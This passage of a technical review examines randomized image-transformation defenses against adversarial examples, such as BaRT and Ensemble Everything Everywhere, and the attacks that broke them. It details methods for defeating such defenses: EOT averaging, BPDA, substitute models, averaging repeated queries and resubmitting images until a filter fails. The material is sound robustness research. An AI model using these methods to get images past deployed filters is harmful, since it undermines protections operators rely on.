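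A plain attack averages over random draws across its many steps, as in Gao's test with random rotations. Suppose raising a pixel value increases the loss in 60% of draws and lowers it in 40%. An attacker who takes 50 steps, each based on one draw, moves the pixel up about 30 times and down about 20, for a net gain of ten steps, give or take seven. An attacker who takes ten steps, each averaging five equally strong draws, moves the pixel up about 68% of the time, for a net gain of between three and four steps, give or take three. Both attackers compute 50 gradients and make similar progress relative to the noise.

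This works best with small steps, because the image changes little from one step to the next and successive draws give estimates of nearly the same gradient. Small steps also protect earlier progress. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 4/255, two wrong draws in a row return a pixel from the edge of the budget to its original value. With steps of 0.5/255, it takes sixteen. In their appendix, Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that plain PGD did better with small steps and EOT with large ones because less noisy gradients let the attack take larger steps.

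Of the five defenses, only cropping and resizing transform the input at random before classifying it. The third defense randomises the inside of the network, and the detector adds noise to check whether an image is suspicious. The discontinuous activation keeps only the largest values in each layer and involves no randomness. Gao and colleagues included it because the published attack on it depended heavily on averaging.

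Averaging did help once the randomness was strong enough. In a test of randomized smoothing on ImageNet, Gao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range of pixel values. A targeted attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. They conclude that most earlier random defenses had too little randomness to hinder even a standard attack, and that adding more, as BaRT does, is a promising way to strengthen them. But they also prove, for a simplified case, that the protection shrinks as training makes the model less sensitive to the randomness.

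### Randomness without a purpose

Tramèr and colleagues draw a general lesson from a defense for speech recognition. The defense transcribes both the whole recording and its opening part, and treats the recording as adversarial if the two transcripts disagree. In the hardest version, the opening part ends at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through the recording.

The attackers optimised for fixed cut-off points of 25%, 50% and 75% at once. The resulting recordings also worked at the points in between, and fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The median distortion rose only from 41 without the defense to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that randomness rarely helps a defense unless it has a principled role. They do not define "principled", but randomized smoothing would be a natural example, since its guarantee depends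 on the known distribution of the noise.

One speech detector is limited evidence for this lesson, but the same paper also covers Mixup Inference, which is closer to a random image transform. The defense blends the input with randomly chosen other images, giving the input a weight of 60%, and averages the network's raw outputs over 15 blends. The underlying network was adversarially trained and had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the blending, and the designers reported about 57% with it.

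Their adaptive attack had computed several perturbations separately and then averaged them. Averaging perturbations that each failed is unlikely to produce one that works. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. Under this stronger attack, the network was 1.4 percentage points more accurate with random blending than without it. Tramèr and colleagues stress, however, that they do not consider such techniques worthless, and that some versions may improve robustness if a strong evaluation supports them.

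### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's Ensemble Everything Everywhere is the most recent of these defenses to fail and the one that most resembles a barrage. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise to each, and randomly varies position, contrast and colour. The network processes all the copies together. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax rescales them so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes one of the higher scores for each class instead of the mean.

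The defense looked promising. It kept high accuracy on clean images without adversarial training. When an attacker started from a blank image and optimised it to be classified as "cat", the result had cat-like features, as happens with models known to be robust. The defense also held up against AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks that needs no tuning.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first plotted the loss around an image for combinations of two perpendicular directions, one of them towards an adversarial example. With the randomness on, the surface was full of spikes, which hinder gradient descent. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, though one significant local minimum remained. Averaging over many draws gave a surface that was stable overall but still had small spikes.

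They then built an attack in stages. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small pictures as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Perturbations made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
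| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of two attacks for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain PGD with many steps was already more effective than AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how a long attack handles randomness, the implicit averaging that Gao and colleagues had described. The largest gain on CIFAR-10, over 21 percentage points, came from replacing CrossMax with a simple mean while computing the perturbation. Adding EOT next gained only five more points. CrossMax had therefore hidden more of the weakness than the random transforms had, although the last stage, which gained 16 points, also included more draws.

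The attack used a modest number of draws for this mixture of noise, shifts and colour changes, so the sampling was computationally practical. In a separate test on 32 images, using more than 100 draws per step did not consistently reduce accuracy further.

These figures come from a corrected version of the evaluation. In the original version, the attack ran in several stages and, because of a bug, measured its budget from the end of the previous stage rather than from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error. The corrected results, which also include an independent evaluation by a second team, do not show a complete break, but most of the claimed robustness is still lost under attack.

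### Purification with generative models

Some defenses try to clean the picture instead of distorting it. They use a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to replace a suspicious picture with a similar but more natural one. Athalye and colleagues broke an early example, PixelDefend. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought attacking the whole system was impractical because it would take too much computation and the gradients were unusable. BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%. An attack on a similar defense, Defense-GAN, succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images, even though suitable adversarial examples existed.

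DiffPure, a 2022 defense, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It adds enough fresh random noise to the input to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. In their appendix, Gao and colleagues expect it to share the weakness of other random preprocessing. The noise makes the classifier less predictable and so harder to attack, but removing the noise undoes this. They argue that if the removal were perfect, attacking the whole system would amount to attacking the original classifier.

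They also criticise the tests behind DiffPure's reported robustness. The attacks used 100 steps with 20 to 30 draws, fewer than attackers had needed against some simpler defenses. DiffPure's designers had not looked for adversarial images that fit the diffusion model's learned distribution of natural images and so pass through it unchanged.

Gao and colleagues could not finish their attack on DiffPure. On a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours, and attacking a single ImageNet image needed more memory than the card had. Their doubts about the defense are therefore an untested prediction. Computing gradients can be a serious obstacle for researchers with ordinary equipment, even if a better-funded attacker could manage it.

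### What past failures say about larger barrages

Defenders can answer that these failures prove nothing about much larger random spaces, since most of the broken defenses were fixed or only mildly random. *ATHENA* (2020), which combines many classifiers that each specialise in one transform, argues that two or three transforms rarely work against every type of attack, but that weak defenses can complement each other as their number and variety grow. Gao's experiments with strong noise also support the defenders, since attacks became harder as the randomness increased.

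Sceptics reply that the burden of proof is on the defender. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because a single successful attack is enough to break the defense. Zhang and colleagues add that after so many failures a new defense of this kind needs unusually strong evidence, though they concede that old ideas can deserve another look. Adversarial training, for example, revived an approach that others had wrongly dismissed.

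Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses before they knew the results, from papers accepted at leading conferences, and reported every case, so the failures are also not just a selection of easy targets. That record makes it reasonable to expect the next untested defense to fail, but it cannot establish how the number of samples an attack needs grows with the length of a barrage. If each additional transform shrinks the average gradient relative to the noise, that number could rise steeply, and success against a dozen weaker defenses would not reduce the computation the next attack needs. The 2022 attack by Sitawarin and colleagues on a tuned barrage is more relevant to BaRT than all the earlier breaks, because it had to deal with chains of 14 transforms.

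## The case for limited protection: barrages against attackers who cannot see the model

Most of the attacks that broke earlier random defenses were white-box, but someone trying to get a picture past a commercial image filter can usually only query the model or practise on a substitute. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) repeats an earlier finding that randomization works against these black-box attackers and against gray-box attackers, who know part of the system, but fails against white-box attackers.

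Random transforms make the model's answers noisy, which can mislead a black-box attacker who searches for a perturbation by querying the model. An attacker who computes the perturbation on a substitute network does not rely on those answers during the search, so the transforms help mainly if they stop the finished perturbation from working.

### How random answers mislead a query attack

A score-based attack uses the class scores that the model returns. It tracks the margin m(x), which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and tries to push it below zero. It can estimate the gradient of the margin without seeing the network:

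1. The attacker queries the current image x and records m(x).
2. The attacker adds a small random pattern u, scaled by a factor η, and records m(x + ηu).
3. The difference between the two margins, divided by η, gives the slope in the direction of u.
4. The attacker repeats this for N patterns and averages them, weighting each by its slope:

∇m(x) ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [m(x + ηuᵢ) − m(x)] / η

An attack called NES works this way. Square Attack instead changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the margin falls, so it doesn't need the gradient.

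Both attacks depend on the difference between two answers, but random transforms make answers vary even for the same image. Suppose a change would lower the average margin by 0.02, while the transforms give each answer a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, seven times the effect the attacker is trying to detect, so the attacker gets the direction right only 56% of the time.

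Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed this problem for Gaussian noise. When the defender adds the noise directly to the input, their analysis implies that the attacker misjudges a random change with probability

P = (1/π) · arctan √(2ν/μ)

where ν is the variance of the defender's noise and μ is the variance of the attacker's change. With equal variances, the attacker is wrong 30% of the time. With ten times as much noise as change, the figure is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%.

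The attacker can respond by making larger changes, but a slope measured over a long distance may not match the slope nearby. In one of Nguyen's tests, raising the size setting of the NES patterns from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the defended network's accuracy from 89.5% to 88.0%. Doubling it to 0.2 raised accuracy to 93.6%.

A decision-based attack uses only the model's final label. It picks a direction and uses binary search to find the shortest distance at which the label changes. If the range is 0 to 16 units and the label at 8 is still correct, the search continues between 8 and 16. After one misleading label, the search moves into the wrong half and stays there. If each label has a 10% chance of being misleading, a ten-step search has only a 35% chance of avoiding every error.

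Some of these attacks also use fewer queries by dropping any direction that fails to beat the shortest distance so far. A lucky answer can make that distance look too short, and the attack then discards better directions. Nguyen and colleagues ran the label-only attack SignFlip on VGG19, a standard image network, using CIFAR-10. Adding noise to the input raised accuracy under attack from 6.4% to 86.0% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

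### Averaging the noise away

The attacker's remedy is to submit the same image several times and average the answers. For the example above, with two images per comparison, the numbers are:

| Queries per image | Standard deviation of the difference | Correct direction | Queries for 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 56% | 2,000 |
| 25 | 0.028 | 76% | 50,000 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 92% | 200,000 |

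Halving the error from 0.028 to 0.014 takes four times as many queries. Repeating queries reduces errors more efficiently in the binary search. A majority vote over five answers cuts the error rate per step from 10% to under 1%, so the ten-step search finishes without an error 92% of the time, using 50 queries instead of 10.

An attacker who averages the results of repeated queries can take fewer steps within a fixed query limit. Nguyen and colleagues measured the net effect on VGG19 with 10,000 queries per image. They compared noise on the input with their own defense, which adds noise to the network's intermediate layers. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

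| Attack | No defense | Input noise, single queries | Input noise, ten averaged | Internal noise, single queries | Internal noise, ten averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.1 | 27.1 | 3.2 | 58.4 | 23.1 |
| SignHunter | 0.3 | 21.8 | 7.6 | 42.4 | 17.0 |
| NES | 16.6 | 58.0 | 78.8 | 77.9 | 86.0 |

Averaging repeated measurements removed nearly all the protection that input noise gave against Square Attack, and more than half of what internal noise gave. Averaging made NES weaker, probably because NES already combines many noisy measurements in each update, so repeating them mostly wastes queries.

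Noise also worked well alongside adversarial training. Against Square Attack with 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with internal noise alone and 77.8% with both. The tests of averaging attacks did not include this combination.

The noise on VGG19 was mild and lowered clean accuracy by only about 1.4 points. A barrage changes the image far more from one query to the next, so an attacker would need more repetitions to average out the randomness. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noisy model's average output equals the original network's output. That is not true of BaRT, so an attacker who averages would be attacking the average of the barrage, which may be harder to fool than an unprotected network.

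### Query attacks in 2026

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested input noise on ImageNet. They ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) on 1,000 images that the undefended network classified correctly. For WideResNet-50, accuracy under attack rose from 1.6% without a defense to 46.4% with weak noise and 53.3% with stronger noise. Without an attack, the weak noise caused errors on 2.6% of the images and the stronger noise on 4.2%.

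They also tried three adaptive versions of the attack. One reverses direction when progress stalls, one accepts half of the changes that seem to make things worse, and one accepts such changes less and less often as it runs. None did noticeably better against noise than the standard version. But these versions don't average repeated queries, the tactic that worked best against input noise in Nguyen's tests, so these results are weak evidence of how well noise would stop a well-prepared attacker.

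Fu and colleagues do consider repeated queries when they discuss their own defense. That defense keeps the label but distorts the reported margin by a fixed rule with many jumps, so a lower reported margin need not mean the attack is progressing. They rejected a random version in which each query returns one of two distorted values. An attacker could repeat the query until both values appear and then follow the larger one, which always rises and falls with the true margin. They say this takes five queries on average when both values are equally likely, but it takes three, one for the first value and an average of two more for the other. This method does not carry over to a barrage, because a barrage has far more than two possible outputs.

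Randomness has an advantage over defenses that distort only a model's scores when a service returns only labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defense neither helps nor harms in this setting, because it never changes a label. Nguyen and colleagues tested an earlier defense of the same kind, and the SignFlip attack reduced VGG19's accuracy to 5.7% with it and 6.4% without any defense.

### BaRT against substitute models

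*Beware the Black-Box* tested BaRT itself, but left out attacks that rely only on queries because they perform poorly against even slight randomness. It used substitute networks instead, in an attack with four steps:

1. The attacker takes some or all of the training images and has the defended model label them.
2. The attacker trains a small substitute network on these labels.
3. The attacker makes a slightly altered copy of each image, chosen to change the substitute's output, has the defended model label the larger set and trains again.
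4. After four rounds of training, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and submits the results to the defended model.

When the attacker starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the set doubles three times, and the defended model labels 400,000 different images. Random mistakes in the labels matter less here than in a query search, because training on so many examples averages them out. A weaker version of the attack uses the original labels and never queries the defense.

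The researchers rebuilt BaRT with advice from its designers and also tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Two of BaRT's ten groups need colour, so the longest chain on Fashion-MNIST has eight transforms. The table gives accuracy in percent under the momentum iterative method, which was the strongest attack on the unprotected networks. This method is a relative of PGD that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps.

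| Dataset | k | Clean images | Substitute trained on original labels | Substitute trained on the defense's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no defense | 92.8 | 38.4 | 25.9 |
| | 1 | 85.7 | 47.3 | 39.8 |
| | 4 | 75.1 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| | 7 | 61.1 | 37.5 | 42.6 |
| | 10 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no defense | 93.6 | 35.1 | 11.1 |
| | 1 | 90.4 | 48.8 | 33.9 |
| | 4 | 82.9 | 50.0 | 38.4 |
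| | 6 | 78.2 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| | 8 | 71.4 | 45.9 | 36.5 |

Against the stronger attack, BaRT gained 12 to 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 31 points on Fashion-MNIST. A single transform provided most of that gain. In Raff's white-box tests, doubling the chain from five to ten transforms more than doubled accuracy, but here the longest chains did worse than medium ones. A substitute attack doesn't send gradients through the barrage, so the extra noise of a long chain does little to stop it, while the damage the chain does to the picture still causes errors.

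The Carlini–Wagner attack makes very small changes to images, and these rarely carried over from the substitute. The unprotected CIFAR-10 network still classified 98.6% of the altered images correctly, while BaRT with ten transforms classified only 58.1% correctly, so the transforms themselves must have caused most of the additional errors. The 98.6% is higher than the network's 92.8% accuracy on clean images, so the attacked images were probably easier than the test set as a whole, and the clean and attacked columns in the table are not strictly comparable.

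Long chains of transforms could be worse than no defense. When the attacker had only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the momentum attack left the unprotected network at 79.3% accuracy and BaRT with ten transforms at 46.8%. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, so heavy distortion leaves little to recognise. The paper concludes that defenders have to choose the transforms separately for each dataset.

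A defense without fresh randomness did much better in the same tests. Buffer Zones puts a different fixed, secret transform in front of each of eight classifiers and rejects an image unless all eight agree. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.7%, close to that of BaRT with four transforms, but it stopped 92.6% of the attack images compared with BaRT's 44.3%. The comparison favours Buffer Zones because a rejection counts as a success and BaRT cannot reject images. Three of the paper's four researchers had also helped design Buffer Zones.

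None of the attacks on the substitute used random transforms. Raff and colleagues printed the code for their transforms, so a black-box attacker could put a copy of the barrage in front of the substitute and attack the two together with EOT. The figures in the table may therefore overstate BaRT's protection against an attacker who has read the BaRT paper.

### BaRT under attacks designed for it

If BaRT had held up against white-box attackers too, the claim of limited protection would be too modest. The claim in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* that BaRT has withstood tailored attacks gets only partial support from the paper's own measurements. Its white-box attack, MIME, combines momentum with repeated sampling of the random transforms. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, it gave these results in percent:

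| k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under MIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 95.3 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 92.5 | 43.5 |

In a separate comparison of attacks in the same paper, accuracy was lower, at 8.2% with five transforms and 23.2% with ten. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, BaRT with five transforms kept 11% accuracy, still the best result of any single defense on that dataset. The defense therefore failed almost completely with five transforms but kept some accuracy with ten.

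The 29% figure that the paper cites from earlier work probably describes the related barrage of Sitawarin and colleagues rather than BaRT, because the paper notes that the attack in that work requires differentiable transforms.

The newer results show that BaRT does not have to cause a heavy loss of clean accuracy on small images. With ten transforms, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.5%, compared with 48.7% in *Beware the Black-Box*. The newer BaRT models were probably built on much stronger networks, since even the undefended network in the older tests had only 92.8%.

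The same paper found that adversarial examples made for one defense seldom fooled another. Among eight defenses, an average of 21.6% did, and only 0.8% of those made for BaRT with one transform fooled an adversarially trained network of a different design. The paper therefore proposes that the defender choose at random among several defenses, including BaRT. On CIFAR-10, this mixture kept 63% accuracy against white-box attackers who knew every defense in it, compared with 45% for the best single defense. A barrage may be more useful as one of several defenses than alone.

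### What an attack costs

Raff and colleagues also argue that few attackers can afford the computing time their attacks on BaRT required. The attacks took almost a year on a DGX, an NVIDIA server built for neural networks.

But that computing time went to a research evaluation with many images and settings, and an attacker may need only one picture. If the evaluation attacked 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, a year of computing (8,760 hours) would average about ten and a half minutes per image. With 5,000 images, the average would be an hour and 45 minutes. The attacker also has to train imitation networks for BPDA, but only once, and could share them with others, whereas the defender has to run the transforms on every picture that anyone submits. The computing time may deter someone who wants to alter thousands of pictures, but probably not someone with one valuable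 target.

A better argument for using a barrage against query attacks is that it raises the number of queries needed, and the defender controls their price and rate. In the averaging example, noise raised the number from 2,000 to 200,000. At a tenth of a cent per query, the attack would cost $200 instead of $2, which is still cheap. But with a limit of 1,000 queries a day, it would take 200 days instead of two. A service can also look for the many near-identical pictures that such attacks submit, which averaging makes easier to spot.

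Noise and query limits therefore strengthen each other, but they don't stop every attack. An attacker who already has a borderline image may only need to resubmit it until one random draw of the transforms fails to block it. Another could train a substitute model on public data and use it to prepare an image without querying the target.

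## Can an attacker get useful gradients through the transforms?

A white-box attack on a barrage depends on the quality of the gradients it gets through the transforms. Raff and colleagues included BPDA in their attack on BaRT, and on that basis held that the defense stays robust even when the attacker accounts for masked gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense and found that BPDA gave the attacker worse gradients than ignoring the transforms.

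### The imitation networks

BPDA uses the stand-in only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it for the forward pass, the attack either failed completely or became many times less effective.

According to NVIDIA, BaRT's imitation networks are based on the idea that if a network g closely approximates a transform f, the gradient of g should also approximate the gradient of f.

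The networks are convolutional, which means that each layer computes a pixel from a small square window of the layer before. There are six layers, five with windows of 5 × 5 pixels and a last one with a window of 3 × 3. The input has three kinds of channel:

- three channels for the colours of the image
- two channels for each pixel's row and column
- one channel for each random setting of the transform, with the same value at every pixel

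A crop has four settings, one for each edge, so its network reads nine channels. Training adjusts the network's weights φ to bring its output t̃ close to that of the real transform t, averaged over random settings θ:

min over φ of Σᵢ E[ ‖ t̃(xᵢ; θ, φ) − t(xᵢ; θ) ‖ ]

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The formula compares only pixel values, so training does not directly reward the network for having the right gradient.

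An attacker can differentiate many of these transforms directly, without a stand-in. For example, cropping and then enlarging an image makes each output pixel a weighted average of a few known input pixels, so an attacker can compute the gradient exactly.

### The re-test on Imagenette

For their copy of BaRT, Sitawarin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier on transformed Imagenette images for 30 epochs, or passes through the training set. The defense applied ten transforms to each copy of the image (k = 10). They attacked it using PGD with EOT, with 40 steps of 4/255 and a budget of 16/255. Each figure is an average over ten runs on the same 1,000 test images.

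They kept this attack fixed and changed only how it computed gradients. One version used the imitation networks for most transforms and the identity for a few, as in the original evaluation. Another treated every transform as the identity. The last used exact gradients where available and the imitation networks elsewhere. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Transforms in the defense | No attack | Imitation networks | Identity | Exact where available |
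|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of BaRT's | 88.1 | 52.3 | 36.5 | 25.2 |
| Only the differentiable ones | 87.4 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 26.1 |

Against the nearly complete defense, better gradients cut accuracy under attack from 52.3% to 25.2% with the same number of steps and the same budget. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.28 points either way, so luck in the random draws cannot explain the gap.

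The lower row is the cleaner comparison because exact gradients were available for every transform in it. The defense keeps 65% accuracy when the attack uses the imitation networks, but only 26% when an otherwise identical attack uses exact gradients. Testing with the imitation networks alone would therefore overstate how robust the defense is.

Non-differentiable transforms gave the defense no measurable benefit against the best of these attacks. Accuracy was 25.2% with them and 26.1% without. The main fault in the BPDA attack was therefore that it approximated gradients for transforms whose gradients could be computed exactly.

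### Pixels that move out of reach

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons why the imitation networks failed, but ran no experiments to distinguish between them. The easiest reason to check is that the networks' receptive fields are too small.

A 5 × 5 window extends two pixels from its centre in each direction, and a 3 × 3 window extends one. Six layers in sequence therefore reach

5 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 11 pixels

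In an image 224 pixels wide, each output pixel can depend only on input pixels at most 11 pixels away. Sitawarin and colleagues write "fewer than 11", but their own sum allows exactly 11.

In the earlier kitten example, a crop moved the pixel from row 100 and column 120 to about row 115 and column 133. To compute that output pixel, the imitation network can read only rows 104 to 126 and columns 122 to 144, which don't include the pixel's original position. For this crop, only about a sixth of the output pixels come from positions inside the area the network can read.

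The coordinate channels don't solve the problem, because the network can use them to compute how far the content should move but not to get the colour of a distant pixel. More training wouldn't help either. When the attack computes gradients through the network, the gradient for row 115, column 133 goes to pixels near that position, but the attacker needs to change the pixel at row 100, column 120.

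A strong swirl causes the same difficulty. Any transform that depends on the whole image, such as evening out its distribution of brightness, does too, because a network that takes in only 23 × 23 pixels has no information about the rest of the image.

### Similar pixels, different gradients

Another possible cause is that training stopped at a poor solution even for transforms the networks could have imitated. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 means that a pixel is typically off by 0.1, or about 25/255, which is more than the attacker's budget of 16/255. Some of the networks may have had errors well below 0.01.

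Even a very accurate network can have the wrong gradient. Suppose that a transform leaves a pixel value x unchanged, and that its stand-in computes

g(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(300x)

The output is off by at most 0.01, and the mean squared error is about 0.00005, or 1/200 of the limit. But the slope of g is 1 + 3 · cos(300x), which varies between −2 and 4, while the correct slope is always 1. The stand-in's slope is negative over about 39% of the range, and an attacker who follows it there changes the pixel in the wrong direction. A trained network won't necessarily ripple like this, but a low pixel error does not rule it out.

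NVIDIA's reasoning also cannot hold for rounding, because a stand-in that matched its zero gradient would be useless to the attacker.

### Errors across ten transforms

The remaining two explanations concern chains. The networks were trained on ordinary photographs, but in an attack only the first network in a chain receives one. The eighth may receive a picture that is already grey, swirled and noisy, and a network that is accurate on clean photographs can be inaccurate on such a picture.

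The errors also compound, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all ten stand-ins. Suppose each stand-in returns a gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the correct one, and the errors are independent. After ten transforms, the similarity is roughly

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the gradient values are approximately normally distributed, about 61% of them have the correct sign. With a similarity of 0.8 per transform, the overall similarity is 0.11, and only about 53% of the signs are correct. PGD uses only the signs, so each gradient is then little more useful to the attack than random signs.

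Sitawarin and colleagues add that one poor approximation could ruin the gradient for the whole chain, but their own results suggest that this does not always happen. Their appendix lists 25 transforms, four of them without exact gradients, so about 89% of the ten-transform chains contained at least one of the four. The attack that used exact gradients for the other 21 still did as well as the fully exact attack did on the differentiable version. Either the approximations for those four were adequate, or one or two bad ones do not ruin a chain's gradient.

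Compounding errors could also explain why BaRT's designers could defeat each transform individually. With a single transform, the stand-in receives an ordinary photograph, and its error isn't multiplied by those of other stand-ins. So defeating one transform is weak evidence that the gradients remain useful after ten.

The same effect casts doubt on the finding that longer chains are more robust. Each additional transform made the defense more random, but it also added another imperfect stand-in to the attack. The original experiments cannot show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the randomness and how much from the stand-ins.

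### Why the identity did better

Sitawarin and colleagues were surprised that the identity beat the trained networks. It handles a crop as badly as they do but is close to correct for many other transforms. For instance, adding a fixed amount of noise to a pixel doesn't change how fast the result rises with the original value, so the identity gives the exact gradient unless the result goes outside the valid range. It also has no learned errors to multiply along the chain. This probably explains much of its advantage, although nobody has tested it on individual transforms.

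Researchers still use the identity in place of exact gradients when those take too much time and memory to compute. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes such an attack on defenses that clean images with a diffusion model. On the differentiable version of BaRT, attacks using the identity left accuracy 15 points higher than attacks using exact gradients. The gap may differ for diffusion models, but testing a defense with the identity alone can make it look more robust than it is.

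### A differentiable replacement for rounding

Two transforms in the differentiable group, JPEG compression and the reduction of colour precision, involve rounding. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the rounding function with an approximation from earlier work on JPEG:

round(x) + (x − round(x))³

In the kitten example, colour reduction moved every value to the nearest multiple of 12.75. A value of 108 is 8.47 of these steps. Ordinary rounding gives 8 steps, or 102. The replacement gives

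8 + 0.47³ ≈ 8.10 steps

or about 103.3. Its slope at this point is 3 · 0.47² ≈ 0.66, where ordinary rounding has a slope of zero, so PGD receives a usable signal. The slope falls to zero for values already on a step. Halfway between two steps the function still jumps, although by three quarters of a step instead of a whole one.

BPDA would use such a function only to compute the gradient, and the classifier would still receive 102. Sitawarin and colleagues also use it in the forward pass, so their classifier receives 103.3. Because the defense itself uses the replacement when it makes a prediction, the attacker's gradient is exact for that defense. This avoids the mistake that Athalye and colleagues warned about, in which the attacker computes gradients for a function that the defense doesn't use.

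Replacing rounding with a differentiable function slightly changes the defense. Ordinary rounding erased the attacker's change from 100 to 108, but the replacement maps the two values to about 101.9 and 103.3, so a small part of the change survives. The result for the differentiable version therefore does not directly measure a defense with real rounding. An attacker facing real rounding could still use the same function to approximate gradients with BPDA.

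Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that future random defenses use only differentiable transforms, because researchers can then test them reliably. Non-differentiable transforms added no real protection in the re-test, so defenders would lose little by giving them up, even though differentiable transforms are more convenient for attackers.

### How close the copy was to BaRT

Because Raff's team could not release its code or trained weights, the re-test attacked a reconstruction. It differed from the original in several ways.

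Sitawarin and colleagues left out four of the original transforms. They dropped seam carving because of a patent, wavelet denoising because the published code was incomplete, another denoising method because it was too slow, and mixed salt-and-pepper noise because they already had salt and pepper as separate transforms. The main text reports 26 remaining transforms, but the appendix lists 25.

Seam carving is the omitted transform most likely to matter. It might have made the defense harder to attack, because its choice of which paths of pixels to remove has no ordinary gradient. But once the program has chosen the paths, an attacker with full access can trace each remaining pixel to its original position and send the gradient back there.

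The reconstruction also drew its ten transforms from a single pool, whereas BaRT took one from each of ten groups. With k = 10, every chain in the original contained a swirl and either a crop or seam carving. About a third of the reconstruction's chains contained neither a swirl nor a crop. The long-distance movement in every original chain may have made the original attack's imitation networks perform even worse than those in the reconstruction, and may also have made the defense stronger.

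The attack lacked exact gradients for four transforms. The researchers could have written differentiable versions of two of them, contrast stretching and a denoising method called Chambolle's algorithm, but ran out of time. A more complete attack might have pushed accuracy below 25.2%.

The largest difference between the original test and the re-test is the dataset. Sitawarin and colleagues used Imagenette and did not re-measure BaRT's 36% on ImageNet. If that figure fell in the same proportion as the one on Imagenette, it would be about 17%, but there is no reason to expect the same proportion. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them nearly alike, so an attacker has more similar wrong labels to aim for. The re-test is strong evidence that the original attack was too weak and that 36% is too high, but it does not establish the correct figure.

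### Experiments that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to attack the original model on ImageNet, using exact gradients wherever they exist. Researchers who don't have the original weights could instead train a new model on ImageNet with the published transforms and the rule of one transform per group. Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the computing resources for a thorough study at that scale.

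Such a test should cover every chain length from one to ten, with both the imitation networks and exact gradients. If accuracy still doubled between five and ten transforms under exact gradients, that would support the idea that different random draws require conflicting perturbations. Much of BaRT's apparent strength would have come from errors in the imitation networks if accuracy leveled off instead.

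Researchers could distinguish the four proposed causes with less computation, without running an attack. For each differentiable transform, they could compute the imitation network's gradient and the exact gradient for the same image and compare their directions. They could then train the networks on partly transformed images, or use a design that can move content over long distances, and see which change brings the gradients closer together.

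Transforms with no exact gradient are harder to judge, since an attack may again fail because it relies on a poor approximation. In conference slides on the work, Sitawarin and colleagues advise keeping such transforms out of random defenses until a reliable black-box attack or a better way to approximate gradients exists. They list black-box and standardised attacks on random defenses as an open problem.

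The classifier still got 26% of the images right after 40 steps of PGD on the differentiable version, even though the attacker had exact gradients. Those gradients vary from one random draw of the transforms to the next.

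## Is gradient noise a lasting obstacle or an optimization problem?

Exact gradients remove the errors introduced by the networks that imitate the transforms, but each gradient is still computed for a single random draw of the transforms. Raff and colleagues think the gradients differ between draws because no perturbation works against enough of them, in which case a better search would not find one. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the differences as sampling noise that an attacker can average away.

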